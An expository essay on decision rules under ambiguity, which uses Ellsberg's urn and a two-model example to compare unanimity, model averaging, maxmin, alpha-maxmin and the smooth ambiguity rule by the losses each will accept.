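# Smooth ambiguity and alpha-maxmin as rules between unanimity and model averaging

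## What do unanimity and model averaging each protect against?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a company, a government) should choose among options whose outcomes it cannot foresee. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can assign a probability to each possible outcome, but often it can't. Two climate models, or two readings of the same medical evidence, may both be plausible but give different probabilities, and the agent has to act without knowing which is right. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, lists related terms from other fields: Knightian uncertainty in macroeconomics, deep uncertainty in climate science, and model uncertainty in several disciplines.

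An agent in this position can follow one of two simple policies. Under unanimity, it does nothing new unless the change looks acceptable under every plausible model. Under model averaging, it weights the models by how plausible they seem, averages them and acts on the result. Two other rules lie between these. Alpha-maxmin combines an act's worst case with its best case, and the smooth ambiguity rule weights the models but is more cautious when they disagree. How useful a compromise could be depends on what each simple policy protects against and what the agent gives up by following it.

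### Acts, models and Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg introduced the field's standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. The agent can bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random, for a prize of $100.

The colour of the drawn ball is the *state* of the world. Each bet is an *act*, an option whose outcome depends on the state. *Utility* is a number for how good the agent finds an outcome, and an act's *expected utility* is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A *model*, which economists also call a prior, assigns a probability to every state. There are 61 models of the urn, one for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of these models is right, as distinct from the ordinary chance that remains within any one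 of them.

Let winning have utility 90 and losing utility 0. The expected utility of a bet is then simply the number of balls that win it. With *k* for the number of black balls:

| Bet on | Expected utility if there are *k* black balls | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| black | *k* | 0 | 60 |
| red or yellow | 90 − *k* | 30 | 90 |
| black or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60 |

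Most people whom Ellsberg asked preferred red to black, and also preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single value of *k* is consistent with both choices. The first requires *k* to be below 30, while the second requires 60 to exceed 90 − *k*, so that *k* is above 30. Ellsberg was challenging the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose postulates imply that a rational agent behaves as if it assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people neither wish nor tend to conform to those postulates in such cases, and that no observer could infer probabilities from their choices. Savage himself violated the postulates when Ellsberg tested him.

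### Averaging, maxmin and unanimity

Model averaging has no single inventor. It is what Bayesian decision theory, in the line of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, prescribes to an agent that has probabilities for the models themselves. Write μ(*m*) for the weight on model *m*, and E*ₘ*[u(*f*)] for the expected utility of act *f* under that model. The agent ranks acts by

V(*f*) = Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · E*ₘ*[u(*f*)].

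Expectations are linear, so this sum equals the expected utility of *f* under a single model, the μ-weighted mixture of all the models. An averaging agent therefore treats the 61 possible urns as one urn with the average number of black balls, and ambiguity does not affect its choices. No choice of weights can then reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. If the average number of black balls is below 30, the agent prefers red to black but also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". If the average is exactly 30, the agent is indifferent in both cases.

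Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does reproduce it. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper of 1986 that became a journal article in 1989, they supposed that a person with too little information to settle on one model keeps a whole set *M* of them and, being averse to uncertainty, judges each act by the model that is worst for it:

V(*f*) = min over *m* in *M* of E*ₘ*[u(*f*)].

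Under this rule, called maxmin, red scores 30 against 0 for black, and "black or yellow" scores 60 against 30 for "red or yellow", matching the preferences of most of Ellsberg's subjects. Gilboa and Schmeidler traced sets of priors to work by Cedric Smith in 1961 and connected their rule to the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, under which a decision-maker minimises the largest possible loss.

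The unanimity rule compares two acts model by model. Act *f* ranks at least as high as act *g* when

E*ₘ*[u(*f*)] ≥ E*ₘ*[u(*g*)] for every *m* in *M*.

Truman Bewley set out the unanimity rule in a 1986 discussion paper, published in 2002 as *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. The title refers to Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. The mathematics was older, and Bewley credited Robert Aumann, Smith, Peter Walley and others with it. His version uses a strict inequality. *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) uses the weak inequality above, so an act that only ties with the alternative under some model can still pass.

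Maxmin and unanimity both keep a set of models, but each relaxes a different standard axiom that model averaging satisfies. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two acts. Independence requires that an agent who prefers *f* to *g* also prefers a coin toss between *f* and any third act to a coin toss between *g* and that same act. Bewley's unanimity rule, as Hill (2016) notes, retains all the standard axioms except completeness. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule keeps completeness but requires independence only when the third act pays the same in every state.

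They weakened independence for a reason the urn illustrates. A bet on black has a worst case of 0, and so does a bet on yellow. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent holds, the agent's expected utility is *k*/2 + (60 − *k*)/2 = 30 under every model, the same as for the bet on red. The mixture has a better worst case than either bet alone because each bet does well where the other does badly. Full independence rules out any such benefit from hedging, but an agent that worries about worst cases wants to allow it.

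### Why unanimity favours the status quo

The unanimity rule does not rank a bet on red against a bet on black, because red is the better bet if the urn holds 10 black balls and the worse one if it holds 50. It does not rank the other pair of bets either, for the same reason. Bewley conceded that his theory leaves Ellsberg's choices indeterminate, so the experiments neither confirm nor contradict it. He considered it an advantage of maxmin that it accounts for those choices.

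When two acts are unranked, the agent needs another rule to choose between them. Bewley proposed inertia, under which the agent keeps the *status quo*, meaning whatever happens if it does nothing new, unless another act ranks above it. The *gain* of an act under a model is its expected utility minus that of the status quo. The agent then leaves the status quo for an act only if the act's gain is non-negative under every model in the set.

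Suppose the agent holds the bet on red and someone offers to exchange it for the bet on black. The gain from swapping is *k* − 30, which ranges from −30 to +30 across the models, so the agent declines. If it held the bet on black instead, the gain from swapping to red would be 30 − *k*, and it would decline that too. Two agents with identical beliefs and tastes can therefore keep different bets, each unwilling to swap. A maxmin agent holding the bet on black would swap to red, because the worst-case value is 30 for red and 0 for black.

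The same reluctance appears in prices. If stakes are small enough that utility is roughly linear in money, a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is black has an expected value between 0 and 67 cents, depending on the probability used. Because of inertia, the agent will pay nothing for the ticket, but if it already has one, it won't sell for less than 67 cents. For a ticket on red, the buying and selling prices are both 33 cents. Bewley thought that gaps like this might explain why markets for some kinds of insurance don't exist, and why people who disagree so seldom bet with each other. Two such agents will bet on an event only if the lowest probability that one gives it exceeds the highest that the other gives it.

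Bewley stated explicitly that inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not a consequence of it, and that choosing an act the agent cannot compare with its starting point would be equally rational. He argued for inertia on the grounds that it prevents a money pump. An agent that switches on a whim between unranked acts might pay a small fee to go from A to B, then switch to C and back to A, ending up with A minus the fee. Under inertia, no step lowers expected utility under any model, so the agent cannot end up with A minus a fee, which is worse than A under all of them.

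Frick and colleagues treat unranked pairs differently, by giving the agent two rankings. The first is incomplete, follows the unanimity rule, and covers comparisons the agent finds uncontroversial. The second is complete and applies when the agent must choose. It is alpha-maxmin, with maxmin as a special case. When unanimity leaves two acts unranked, the agent therefore need not keep the status quo, but its protection then depends on the rule used to complete the ranking.

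### A proposal and two models

In a smaller example than the urn, the status quo is worth 0 under each of two models, A and B. The agent gives weight 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B. A proposal gains 1 under A and loses *L* under B. These are expected utilities, so if B is right, the agent loses *L* on average, and the actual result could be better or worse.

Under the unanimity rule the agent needs 1 ≥ 0 and −*L* ≥ 0. It accepts only if *L* is 0 or less, that is, if the proposal does no harm under B at all. (Maxmin gives the same verdict here, because the status quo is worth the same under both models.) The weights never enter. Under averaging the agent accepts when

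0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × *L* ≥ 0,

which holds for any *L* up to 99. In general, if B has weight ε, the ceiling is (1 − ε)/ε. At a weight of one in a million that is 999,999.

The *loss limit* for a model is the most that an accepted act can lose in expectation under that model, relative to the status quo. Unanimity sets this limit at zero for every model in the set, so acting does not make the agent worse off in expectation, whichever of those models is right. It does not protect against models outside the set.

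The drawback of unanimity is that a single model can block a proposal, however little weight the agent gives that model. If *L* is 0.001, the proposal gains 1 under a model that the agent is 99% sure of and loses 0.001 under B. Its average gain is 0.98999, but the unanimity rule still rejects it, and would do so even if B's weight were one in a billion. Adding a model to the set can rule out acts but never permit new ones, so an agent that considers more ways it could be wrong tends to have fewer acts available. If the set is large enough, and most proposals are harmful under some far-fetched model, the agent may end up doing nothing new.

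Manski makes a related objection to the convention in medical trials of keeping the existing treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. He argues that such a test fixes error probabilities without regard to how much patients lose when an error occurs. The parallel with unanimity is loose, because a test allows some errors and unanimity allows none. But unanimity also ignores the size of gains and losses and depends only on their sign, so a tiny loss under B outweighs any gain under A.

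The agent could require unanimity only among models whose weight is above some threshold, say one in a thousand, but then a very small difference in evidence can decide whether a model counts at all. The rule would reject any act that does slight harm under a model with weight 0.0011, yet it could allow an act that would be ruinous if a model with weight 0.0009 were true.

Averaging avoids both the paralysis and the cliff edge. It protects against proposals whose weighted losses exceed their weighted gains, by the agent's own weights. But it can offer little protection against losses under a single model. However large a loss *L* is, averaging will accept it under model B in exchange for a gain of 1 under A if B's weight is no more than 1/(1 + *L*). The largest acceptable loss also rises with the promised gain. At the original weight of 0.01, a proposal that gains 1,000 under A can lose 99,000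 under B and still be accepted.

This would matter less if agents could be sure of very small weights. A proposal with *L* = 999,000 barely passes when B has weight one in a million. But a tenfold error is easy to make about something so improbable, and if the right weight was one in a hundred thousand, the average gain is about −9, a loss nine times the size of the hoped-for gain.

Unanimity therefore sets a loss limit of zero, at the risk of never acting, while averaging allows a limit that grows without bound as the weight on a model shrinks. Alpha-maxmin (when it puts some weight on the best case) and smooth ambiguity are attractive compromises because both remove the *strict veto*, the power of one model to block any act with a negative gain under it, and both can remain more cautious than averaging. But being more cautious than averaging is a weak guarantee when averaging can accept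 a loss of 999,999 for a gain of 1. Without a strict veto, the question in the two-model case is how large *L* can get before the agent refuses, and whether that limit holds as the weight on B goes to zero.

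## How does alpha-maxmin mix the worst and the best case?

An agent that follows alpha-maxmin looks at two numbers for each act: its expected utility under the model that is worst for it, and its expected utility under the model that is best for it. The agent ranks acts by a weighted average of the two,

V(*f*) = α · min E*ₘ*[u(*f*)] + (1 − α) · max E*ₘ*[u(*f*)],

where the minimum and the maximum run over the models *m* in the set *M*. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight on the worst case. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 the agent looks only at the best case. Some authors attach α to the best case instead, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) does, and TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call it a coefficient of optimism. Under that convention an α of 0.9 means a bold agent. Under the one above it means a cautious agent.

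### Hurwicz's rule for complete ignorance

The rule predates the idea of a set of models. Leonid Hurwicz introduced it in a 1951 note for the Cowles Commission. He considered an agent that has too little evidence to assign probabilities to the possible states but knows what payoff an act would give in each one. He suggested that the agent take a weighted average of the act's highest and lowest payoffs.

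The essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* traces this history and argues that his main interest lay in a wider class of rules, namely all those under which only an act's best and worst payoffs matter. The weights could, for instance, vary with the gap between the two. By the end of 1951 Hurwicz had proved that a few harmless-looking conditions leave the agent with no other kind of rule. The essay simplifies them to four:

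1. Preferences are transitive, and the agent likes every act at least as much as itself.
2. If one act pays at least as much as another in every state, the agent likes it at least as much. If it pays strictly more in every state, the agent prefers it.
3. Reshuffling an act's payoffs among the states makes no difference to the agent.
4. If neither of two acts pays differently in two of the states, the agent can merge those states into one without changing how it ranks the acts.

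With three states, the proof compares the act (0, 0, 1), which pays 0 in the first two states and 1 in the third, with (1, 1, 0). Each act pays the same amount in the first two states, so the agent can merge them, which turns the acts into (0, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in the order of their payoffs, so the agent is indifferent between them, and therefore between (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Reordering the payoffs of (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, 1), so the agent is also indifferent between (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any act (0, *c*, 1) with *c* between 0 and 1 pays at least as much as (0, 0, 1) and at most as much as (0, 1, 1) in every state. The agent is therefore indifferent among all three, and the middle payoff has no influence.

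The result depends mostly on the fourth condition. An agent without probabilities has no reason to divide the possibilities into three states rather than two or thirty, so it can't judge an act by how many states the act does well in.

Hurwicz credited his conditions to a discussion paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff. Also in 1951, Milnor studied several criteria of this kind axiomatically for the RAND Corporation, in *Games Against Nature*. Kenneth Arrow later helped Hurwicz tidy up the proof, and their joint version, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, appeared as an appendix to a book they edited. The result also holds in other set-ups. In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis use no list of states and assume that the agent knows only which consequences each act might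 have. From two axioms, they also derive the rules that consider only extreme consequences.

The act (0, 1, 1) pays more than (0, 0, 1) in one state and no less in the others, so it seems plainly better, yet the agent has to be indifferent between them. The four conditions therefore contradict the further condition that the agent prefers an act that is never worse and sometimes better. Johan Gustafsson independently found much the same inconsistency, starting from axioms that go back to Milnor.

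### From payoffs to models

Hurwicz's rule in its original form can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn. Each of the four bets pays $0 at worst and $100 at best, so an agent that averaged those payoffs would be indifferent among all of them, as Ellsberg pointed out. He added that theorists usually prescribe such rules for complete ignorance, but his subjects knew that exactly a third of the balls were red. This ruled out most conceivable distributions and left a limited set of reasonable ones.

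The modern rule takes the best and worst cases over such a set, and it averages expected utilities where Hurwicz averaged payoffs. On the scale where a bet's expected utility is the number of balls that win it, the bet on red is worth 30 under every model and the bet on black is worth between 0 and 60, so

V(red) = 30 and V(black) = 60(1 − α).

The agent prefers red when α is above 1/2. "Black or yellow" is worth 60, while "red or yellow" is worth 30α + 90(1 − α) = 90 − 60α, so the agent prefers "black or yellow" under the same condition. An agent with α above 1/2 therefore makes the choices that most of Ellsberg's subjects made, while one with α below 1/2 makes the opposite pair, which Ellsberg also recorded but less often. At exactly 1/2 the agent is indifferent in both cases. Frick and colleagues suggest that this flexibility has helped make the rule popular in applied work, since experiments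 find both aversion to ambiguity and attraction to it.

### How much an accepted act can lose

In the two-model example the status quo is worth 0, and a proposal gains 1 under model A and loses *L* under model B. Under alpha-maxmin the agent accepts when

−α*L* + (1 − α) · 1 ≥ 0, which means *L* ≤ (1 − α)/α.

| Rule | Largest acceptable loss under B if the gain under A is 1 | If the gain under A is 1,000 |
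|---|---|---|
| Maxmin (α = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.11 | 111 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.33 | 333 |
| α = 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Averaging, weight 0.01 on B | 99 | 99,000 |

The same sum works for any number of models. Suppose the status quo is worth *s* under every model, and an act's lowest gain is −*L* and its highest is *G*. The act's value is then

α(*s* − *L*) + (1 − α)(*s* + *G*) = *s* − α*L* + (1 − α)*G*.

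The agent accepts if this is at least *s*, so an accepted act satisfies

*L* ≤ ((1 − α)/α) · *G*.

*L* is the loss limit under every model in the set, because none predicts a larger loss. The derivation depends on the status quo having the same value under all the models. Otherwise, the model under which the act does worst need not be the one under which switching to the act loses most.

The largest loss the agent accepts doesn't depend on the models' weights. At α = 0.9, the agent won't risk losing more than 0.11 under B for a gain of 1, whether B has a weight of one in a hundred or one in a billion. Under model averaging, the acceptable loss grows without bound as B's weight approaches zero.

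But alpha-maxmin also ignores the weights when they favor caution. Suppose B has a weight of 0.99, A has 0.01, and the proposal loses 0.3 under B. With α = 0.75, its value is 0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025, so the agent accepts. The average gain is 0.01 − 0.297 = −0.287, so an averaging agent with the same beliefs would refuse. Alpha-maxmin can therefore be less cautious than averaging, even when α puts most of the weight on the worst case.

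Leaving out the weights helps when the agent has none to give. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies alpha-maxmin to a planner who protects buildings against earthquakes without knowing how correlated their collapses are. In the paper's motivating example, the planner can either make two of three buildings completely safe and leave the third to collapse, or give each building a two-thirds chance of survival. The first option loses exactly one building, while the second loses one on average, but the buildings might fall together, separately, or anything in between.

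Under the even policy, it is possible that exactly one building falls, as under the concentrated policy, so the even policy's best case is at least as good as the concentrated policy and its worst case is no better. A planner with α = 0 therefore never strictly prefers to concentrate, and a planner with α = 1 never strictly prefers to spread. For α between 0 and 1, the choice also depends on how the planner measures harm. If harm is the square of the number of collapses, the concentrated policy has an expected harm of 1. The even policy's expected harm ranges from 1, if exactly one building falls, to 3, if all three fall together with probability one-third, so every α above 0 favours concentrating. If the planner minds only whether any building falls, the even policy's expected harm ranges from 1/3 to 1, and every α below 1 favours the even policy. This fits the general finding of Blanchet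 and colleagues that a preference for equity goes with a preference for either ambiguity or risk.

The best-case term creates a different problem, because adding a model to the set can make the agent accept an act it would otherwise reject. This cannot happen under unanimity. Add to A and B a far-fetched model C under which the proposal gains 1,000,000. At α = 0.9, the largest acceptable loss under B jumps from 0.11 to about 111,000, however little the agent believes in C. For any loss *L*, the agent will accept the proposal if the set includes a model under which it gains α*L*/(1 − α). No α between 0 and 1 prevents this if utility has no upper bound.

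If utility has an upper bound, so does the worst-case expected loss that the agent will accept. On a scale from 0 to 100 with the status quo at 50, no act can gain more than 50, so an agent with α = 0.9 never accepts a worst-case expected loss above 5.6. An agent with unbounded utility would have to exclude extremely optimistic models from the set. It would then face the same discontinuity as an agent that requires unanimity only among models above some threshold weight.

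### Mixing the worst case with the average

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise that keeps the weights. It is meant for a decision-maker who can guess at the probabilities from previous experience, a guess that Wald's minimax criterion does not use. In their rule, the decision-maker first rules out every procedure whose maximum risk (its expected loss in the worst case) exceeds the minimax level by more than a chosen amount. The decision-maker then picks the remaining procedure with the lowest average risk according to the guess.

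For an agent with models, this means choosing the act with the best average among those whose worst case is within *t* of the best worst case available. If the status quo has the same value under every model, the agent can always secure that value, so the chosen act never loses more than *t* relative to the status quo under any model. This limit stays the same however large a gain some models predict.

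The same compromise has a weighted form that is easier to compare with alpha-maxmin:

V(*f*) = λ · (average expected utility) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case expected utility).

An act that maximises this sum also has the highest average among all acts with a worst case at least as good, because a rival with a higher average would otherwise have a higher sum. In the two-model example, equal shares give

0.5 · (0.99 − 0.01*L*) − 0.5*L* ≥ 0,

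so the proposal passes up to *L* = 0.99/1.01, or 0.98. With a sure status quo the general limit is λ/(1 − λ) times the act's average gain. As B's weight falls to zero the average gain approaches 1, and with equal shares so does the limit, whereas under pure averaging it goes to infinity.

The far-fetched model C also does much less damage under the weighted rule. If C has a weight of one in a million and predicts a gain of 1,000,000, it adds about 1 to the average, and the limit rises from 0.98 to about 1.97. For an agent with α = 0.5, which also puts half the weight on the worst case, C raises the limit from 1 to 1,000,000. However, the agent needs weights to use the weighted rule, and the rule protects against an optimistic model only if that model's weight is small. Economists call this rule ε-contamination. Frick and colleagues treat it as a special case of a broader alpha-maxmin rule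 in which the best case and the worst case can come from different sets of models. In this special case, the set used for the best case contains only one model.

### When alpha-maxmin is maxmin over fewer models

When α is below 1, B no longer has a strict veto. With two models and α at or above 1/2, however, a blend of A and B has one.

Let an act be worth *a* under A and *b* under B. If B is the worse model, the act's value is α*b* + (1 − α)*a*, which is its expected utility under a blended model that gives B probability α. If A is the worse model, the value is α*a* + (1 − α)*b*, the expected utility under a blend that gives B probability 1 − α. When α is at least 1/2, the agent ends up using whichever of these two blends is worse for the act. Every blend in between gives a value in between, so

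V(*f*) = min over *q* from 1 − α to α of [*q* · *b* + (1 − *q*) · *a*].

Alpha-maxmin is maxmin over the blends of the two models that give B a probability between 1 − α and α. At α = 0.9 the range is 10% to 90%, and the agent rejects any proposal that loses under the 90% blend. The proposal's gain under that blend is 0.1 − 0.9*L*, which is negative once *L* exceeds about 0.11. An agent that thinks B is 1% likely acts as if B were 90% likely when B is the bad case, and 10% likely when B is the good case. At α = 1/2 the range shrinks to a single blend, and the agent averages the two models with equal weights.

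Frick and colleagues, extending a result of Marciano Siniscalchi, work out when two descriptions of this kind amount to the same preference. They start from a set *P* of models and a number γ of at least 1. Pick any two models ν and ν′ in *P*, start at ν′, and travel γ times the distance to ν. The point reached is γν + (1 − γ)ν′, and the set of all such points is the *γ-expansion* of *P*. Now take two agents with the same utilities, with weights α₁ ≤ α₂ that both exceed 1/2, and with sets *P*₁ and *P*₂ that each contain more than one model. They rank all acts alike exactly when *P*₁ is the γ-expansion of *P*₂ for

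γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)/(2α₁ − 1).

The agent with the lower α puts less weight on the worst case but has a correspondingly larger set of models. A symmetric condition holds when both weights are below 1/2.

Their example has three states. One agent has α = 3/4 and the set of all blends of the models (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) and (1/6, 5/12, 5/12), where the three numbers are the probabilities of the states. The other agent is a maxmin agent, with the set of all blends of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Here γ = (3/4)/(1/2) = 3/2, and going one and a half times the distance from 1/3 to 2/3 does lead to 5/6. The sums for a few simple bets come out the same:

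| Bet pays 1 in | Probability over the larger set | 3/4 of the worst plus 1/4 of the best | Worst case over the smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| state 1 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| state 2 | 1/12 to 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| state 1 or 2 | 7/12 to 11/12 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The same is true of Ellsberg's urn. If an agent with α = 3/4 considers anything from 0 to 60 black balls possible, it values the bet on black at 15, and so does a maxmin agent that considers only 15 to 45 possible. The two agents also agree on every other bet. Any α between 3/4 and 1 can describe these choices if the range of black balls is adjusted. A lower α can't, because the range would have to include a negative number of black balls.

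Alpha-maxmin can't always be rewritten as maxmin over a smaller set of models. Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, none of which is a blend of the other two. One act gains 1 under A and nothing otherwise, and another gains 1 under B and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.9 each is worth 0.1. A fair coin toss between them gains 1/2 under A, 1/2 under B and nothing under C, so it is worth only 0.05. This can't happen under maxmin with any set of models, because the worst case of a mixture is never below the average of the two worst cases. The same argument works for every α below 1, so with three such models alpha-maxmin is never equivalent to maxmin.

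In general, the smaller set exists exactly when a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either of them. This condition holds for α above 1/2 if the set of models is symmetric around a central one, as in the urn or with two models, because the smaller set is then a shrunken copy of the original. The weighted form of Hodges and Lehmann's rule always meets this condition, because it is maxmin over the models obtained by blending each model in the set with the average.

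Some strict vetoes remain even without a smaller set. Suppose there are again three models, α = 0.9, and a blend gives each model at least 10% of the weight. If an act's best gain is *G* and its worst is −*L*, its gain under the blend is at least 0.1*G* − 0.9*L*, which can't be negative for an accepted act. So the agent never accepts an act that loses under such a blend. With more than ten sufficiently distinct models, no blend can give each of them 10%, and these vetoes disappear. For example, if an act gains 1 under one of eleven models and loses 0.11 under the other ten, the agent accepts it, although its average gain at equal weights is about −0.01.

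### Completing the unanimity ranking

The equivalences above cause trouble for economists' common reading of α as the agent's attitude to ambiguity and the set of models as the ambiguity it perceives. An observer who sees only the choices made with Ellsberg's urn can't tell a moderately cautious agent with a wide range of models from a very cautious agent with a narrow one. According to Frick and colleagues, choices reveal whether α is above or below 1/2 but don't determine its value. Once α is given, choices determine the set, except at α = 1/2. With three states, for example, one agent might fix the probability of state 1 at 1/3 and allow a margin around 1/3 for state 2, while another does the reverse. Neither set contains the other, yet at α = 1/2 both agents behave as if each state had probability 1/3.

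The ambiguity matters in practice for an agent that learns, because two descriptions that lead to the same choices today can lead to different ones after the agent updates its models on the same evidence.

In 2004, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci tried to derive the set of models from an agent's choices. They said that an agent unambiguously prefers *f* to *g* if the agent still prefers *f* after both acts are mixed with any third act in any proportion. This unambiguous ranking follows the unanimity rule for some set of models, and they required alpha-maxmin to use that same set. But Jürgen Eichberger and co-authors showed in 2011 that, when the number of states is finite, this requirement can be met only if α = 1, α = 0 or the set contains a single model.

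In the urn example, an agent with α = 3/4 and the range 0 to 60 makes the same choices as a maxmin agent with the range 15 to 45, so the unambiguous ranking reveals 15 to 45. With α = 3/4 and this revealed range, the formula gives the bet on black a value of 22.5, but the agent values it at 15.

Frick and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the agent's unanimity ranking, which holds its uncontroversial comparisons, as evidence alongside its forced choices. That ranking separates the two urn agents. If each is offered a choice between the bet on black and a sure 10, both take the bet, which they value at 15. For the agent with the range 15 to 45, this choice is uncontroversial because the bet is worth at least 15 under every model. The other agent also has models with fewer than ten black balls, so it takes the bet with reservations. An experimenter might detect such reservations by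 offering the option to change the choice later for a small fee. The unanimity ranking is needed only for bets with two possible outcomes, as long as α isn't exactly 1/2.

*Security-potential dominance* is the axiom that makes alpha-maxmin the way to fill the gaps in the unanimity ranking. It requires the agent to choose an act *f* over an act *g* whenever *f* is more secure and has more potential. *f* is *more secure* than *g* if *f* is uncontroversially at least as good as every sure outcome that *g* is uncontroversially at least as good as. In terms of models, this means that *f*'s worst case is at least as high as *g*'s. *f* has *more potential* than *g* if every sure outcome that is uncontroversially at least as good as *f* is also uncontroversially at least as good as *g*, which means that *f*'s best case is at least as high as *g*'s. The axiom doesn't settle a choice between red and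 black, because red is more secure (30 against 0) and black has more potential (60 against 30).

Frick and colleagues prove that three assumptions together are equivalent to alpha-maxmin. The first is that the uncontroversial ranking satisfies Bewley's axioms. The second is that the forced ranking is complete and satisfies the standard axioms, except that independence holds only for mixtures with sure outcomes. The third is that the two rankings jointly satisfy security-potential dominance. Both rankings use the same set of models, and the set is now unique. α is also unique unless the set has only one model.

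The proof also explains why α is constant, which Hurwicz's original conditions left open. Security-potential dominance implies that an act's value depends only on its worst and best case. Because mixing with sure outcomes doesn't change the forced ranking, shifting and stretching the utility scale doesn't change the agent's choices. We can therefore rescale any act whose best and worst cases differ so that its best case is 0 and its worst case is −1. Every such act reduces to this same pair of numbers, which the agent values at −α.

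Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler had completed unanimity differently in 2010, linking the same pair of rankings with two conditions. *Consistency* requires the forced choice to respect every uncontroversial comparison, and security-potential dominance implies it. *Caution* requires the agent to like a sure outcome at least as much as an act, unless the act is uncontroversially at least as good. Together, the two conditions yield maxmin over the set of models in the unanimity ranking.

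When the status quo is a sure thing, caution gives every model a strict veto, so a loss of 0.001 under B is again enough to block the proposal. In this framework, arguing for alpha-maxmin over maxmin means arguing for dropping caution, and many people would drop it here. But security-potential dominance doesn't replace it with a specific limit, since every α from 0 to 1 satisfies it, including α = 0, where the agent ignores its worst case. The choice of α, and with it the loss limit, needs some other justification.

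The complaint about Hurwicz's conditions also applies to security-potential dominance, with models in place of states. Suppose an agent has 100 models, and two proposals both gain 1 under model A and lose 0.1 under model B. Under the other 98 models, one proposal gains 0.99 and the other loses 0.1. The proposals are equally secure and have equal potential, so the axiom makes the agent indifferent between them. An agent that wants the other 98 models to count has to reject the axiom and find some way to decide how much each model counts.

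## How does the smooth ambiguity rule use weights on models?

Model averaging makes every model count, but it takes no account of how much the models disagree about an act. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that keeps the weights and adds caution about disagreement. The final version, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), appeared in the journal *Econometrica*. Under this rule the agent ranks acts by

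V(*f*) = Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · φ(E*ₘ*[u(*f*)]).

The only new element is φ, an increasing function that the agent applies to each model's expected utility before averaging. If the agent is cautious, φ is concave, meaning it gets flatter as utility rises. A shortfall under one model then lowers the average by more than an equal surplus under an equally weighted model raises it.

### Working out the value of a bet

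The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out the act's expected utility under each model.
2. Apply φ to each of these numbers.
3. Average the results, using the weights μ.
4. Apply the inverse of φ to the average.

The last step converts the average back to the utility scale, so that the agent can compare the act with a sure outcome. This doesn't change the ranking, since φ is increasing.

Ellsberg's urn has *k* black balls, and winning gives a utility of 90. For simplicity, suppose the agent thinks *k* is 0, 30 or 60 and gives each value a weight of one-third. Let φ(*x*) = −exp(−0.05*x*).

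| Bet on | Expected utility if *k* = 0, 30, 60 | φ of each | Average of φ | Value after inverting φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 30, 30, 30 | −0.223, −0.223, −0.223 | −0.223 | 30 |
| black | 0, 30, 60 | −1.000, −0.223, −0.050 | −0.424 | 17.1 |
| red or yellow | 90, 60, 30 | −0.011, −0.050, −0.223 | −0.095 | 47.1 |
| black or yellow | 60, 60, 60 | −0.050, −0.050, −0.050 | −0.050 | 60 |

The agent prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most of Ellsberg's subjects did. An averaging agent with the same weights would be indifferent in both cases. In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) work through a smaller version of the urn and find the same pattern whenever φ is strictly concave and the weights treat the two unknown colours alike. Black then has the same average expected utility as red, but its expected utility varies across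 the models, which a concave φ penalises.

The weights don't have to be symmetric. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the agent expects 39 black balls on average, and an averaging agent would bet on black. With the same φ as before, black is worth only 24.6 to the cautious agent, so it still prefers red. It also prefers "black or yellow", at 60, to "red or yellow", at 41.

### What u, μ and φ stand for

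The utility function u describes the agent's attitude to risk, meaning chance with known probabilities. The weights μ describe the agent's beliefs about which model is right, and the function φ describes the agent's attitude to being unsure which model is right.

Klibanoff and colleagues argue that an agent has reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, even though both come as probabilities, because the probabilities may rest on very different evidence. They imagine a manager who consults several experts about a venture and thinks there is a 20% chance that one particular expert is the best informed. The manager may want to be more careful with this guess than with a known 20% chance in a fair lottery. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, similarly complain that the standard theory requires an agent with no information about a new risk to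 choose some distribution and then act as if the risk were well documented.

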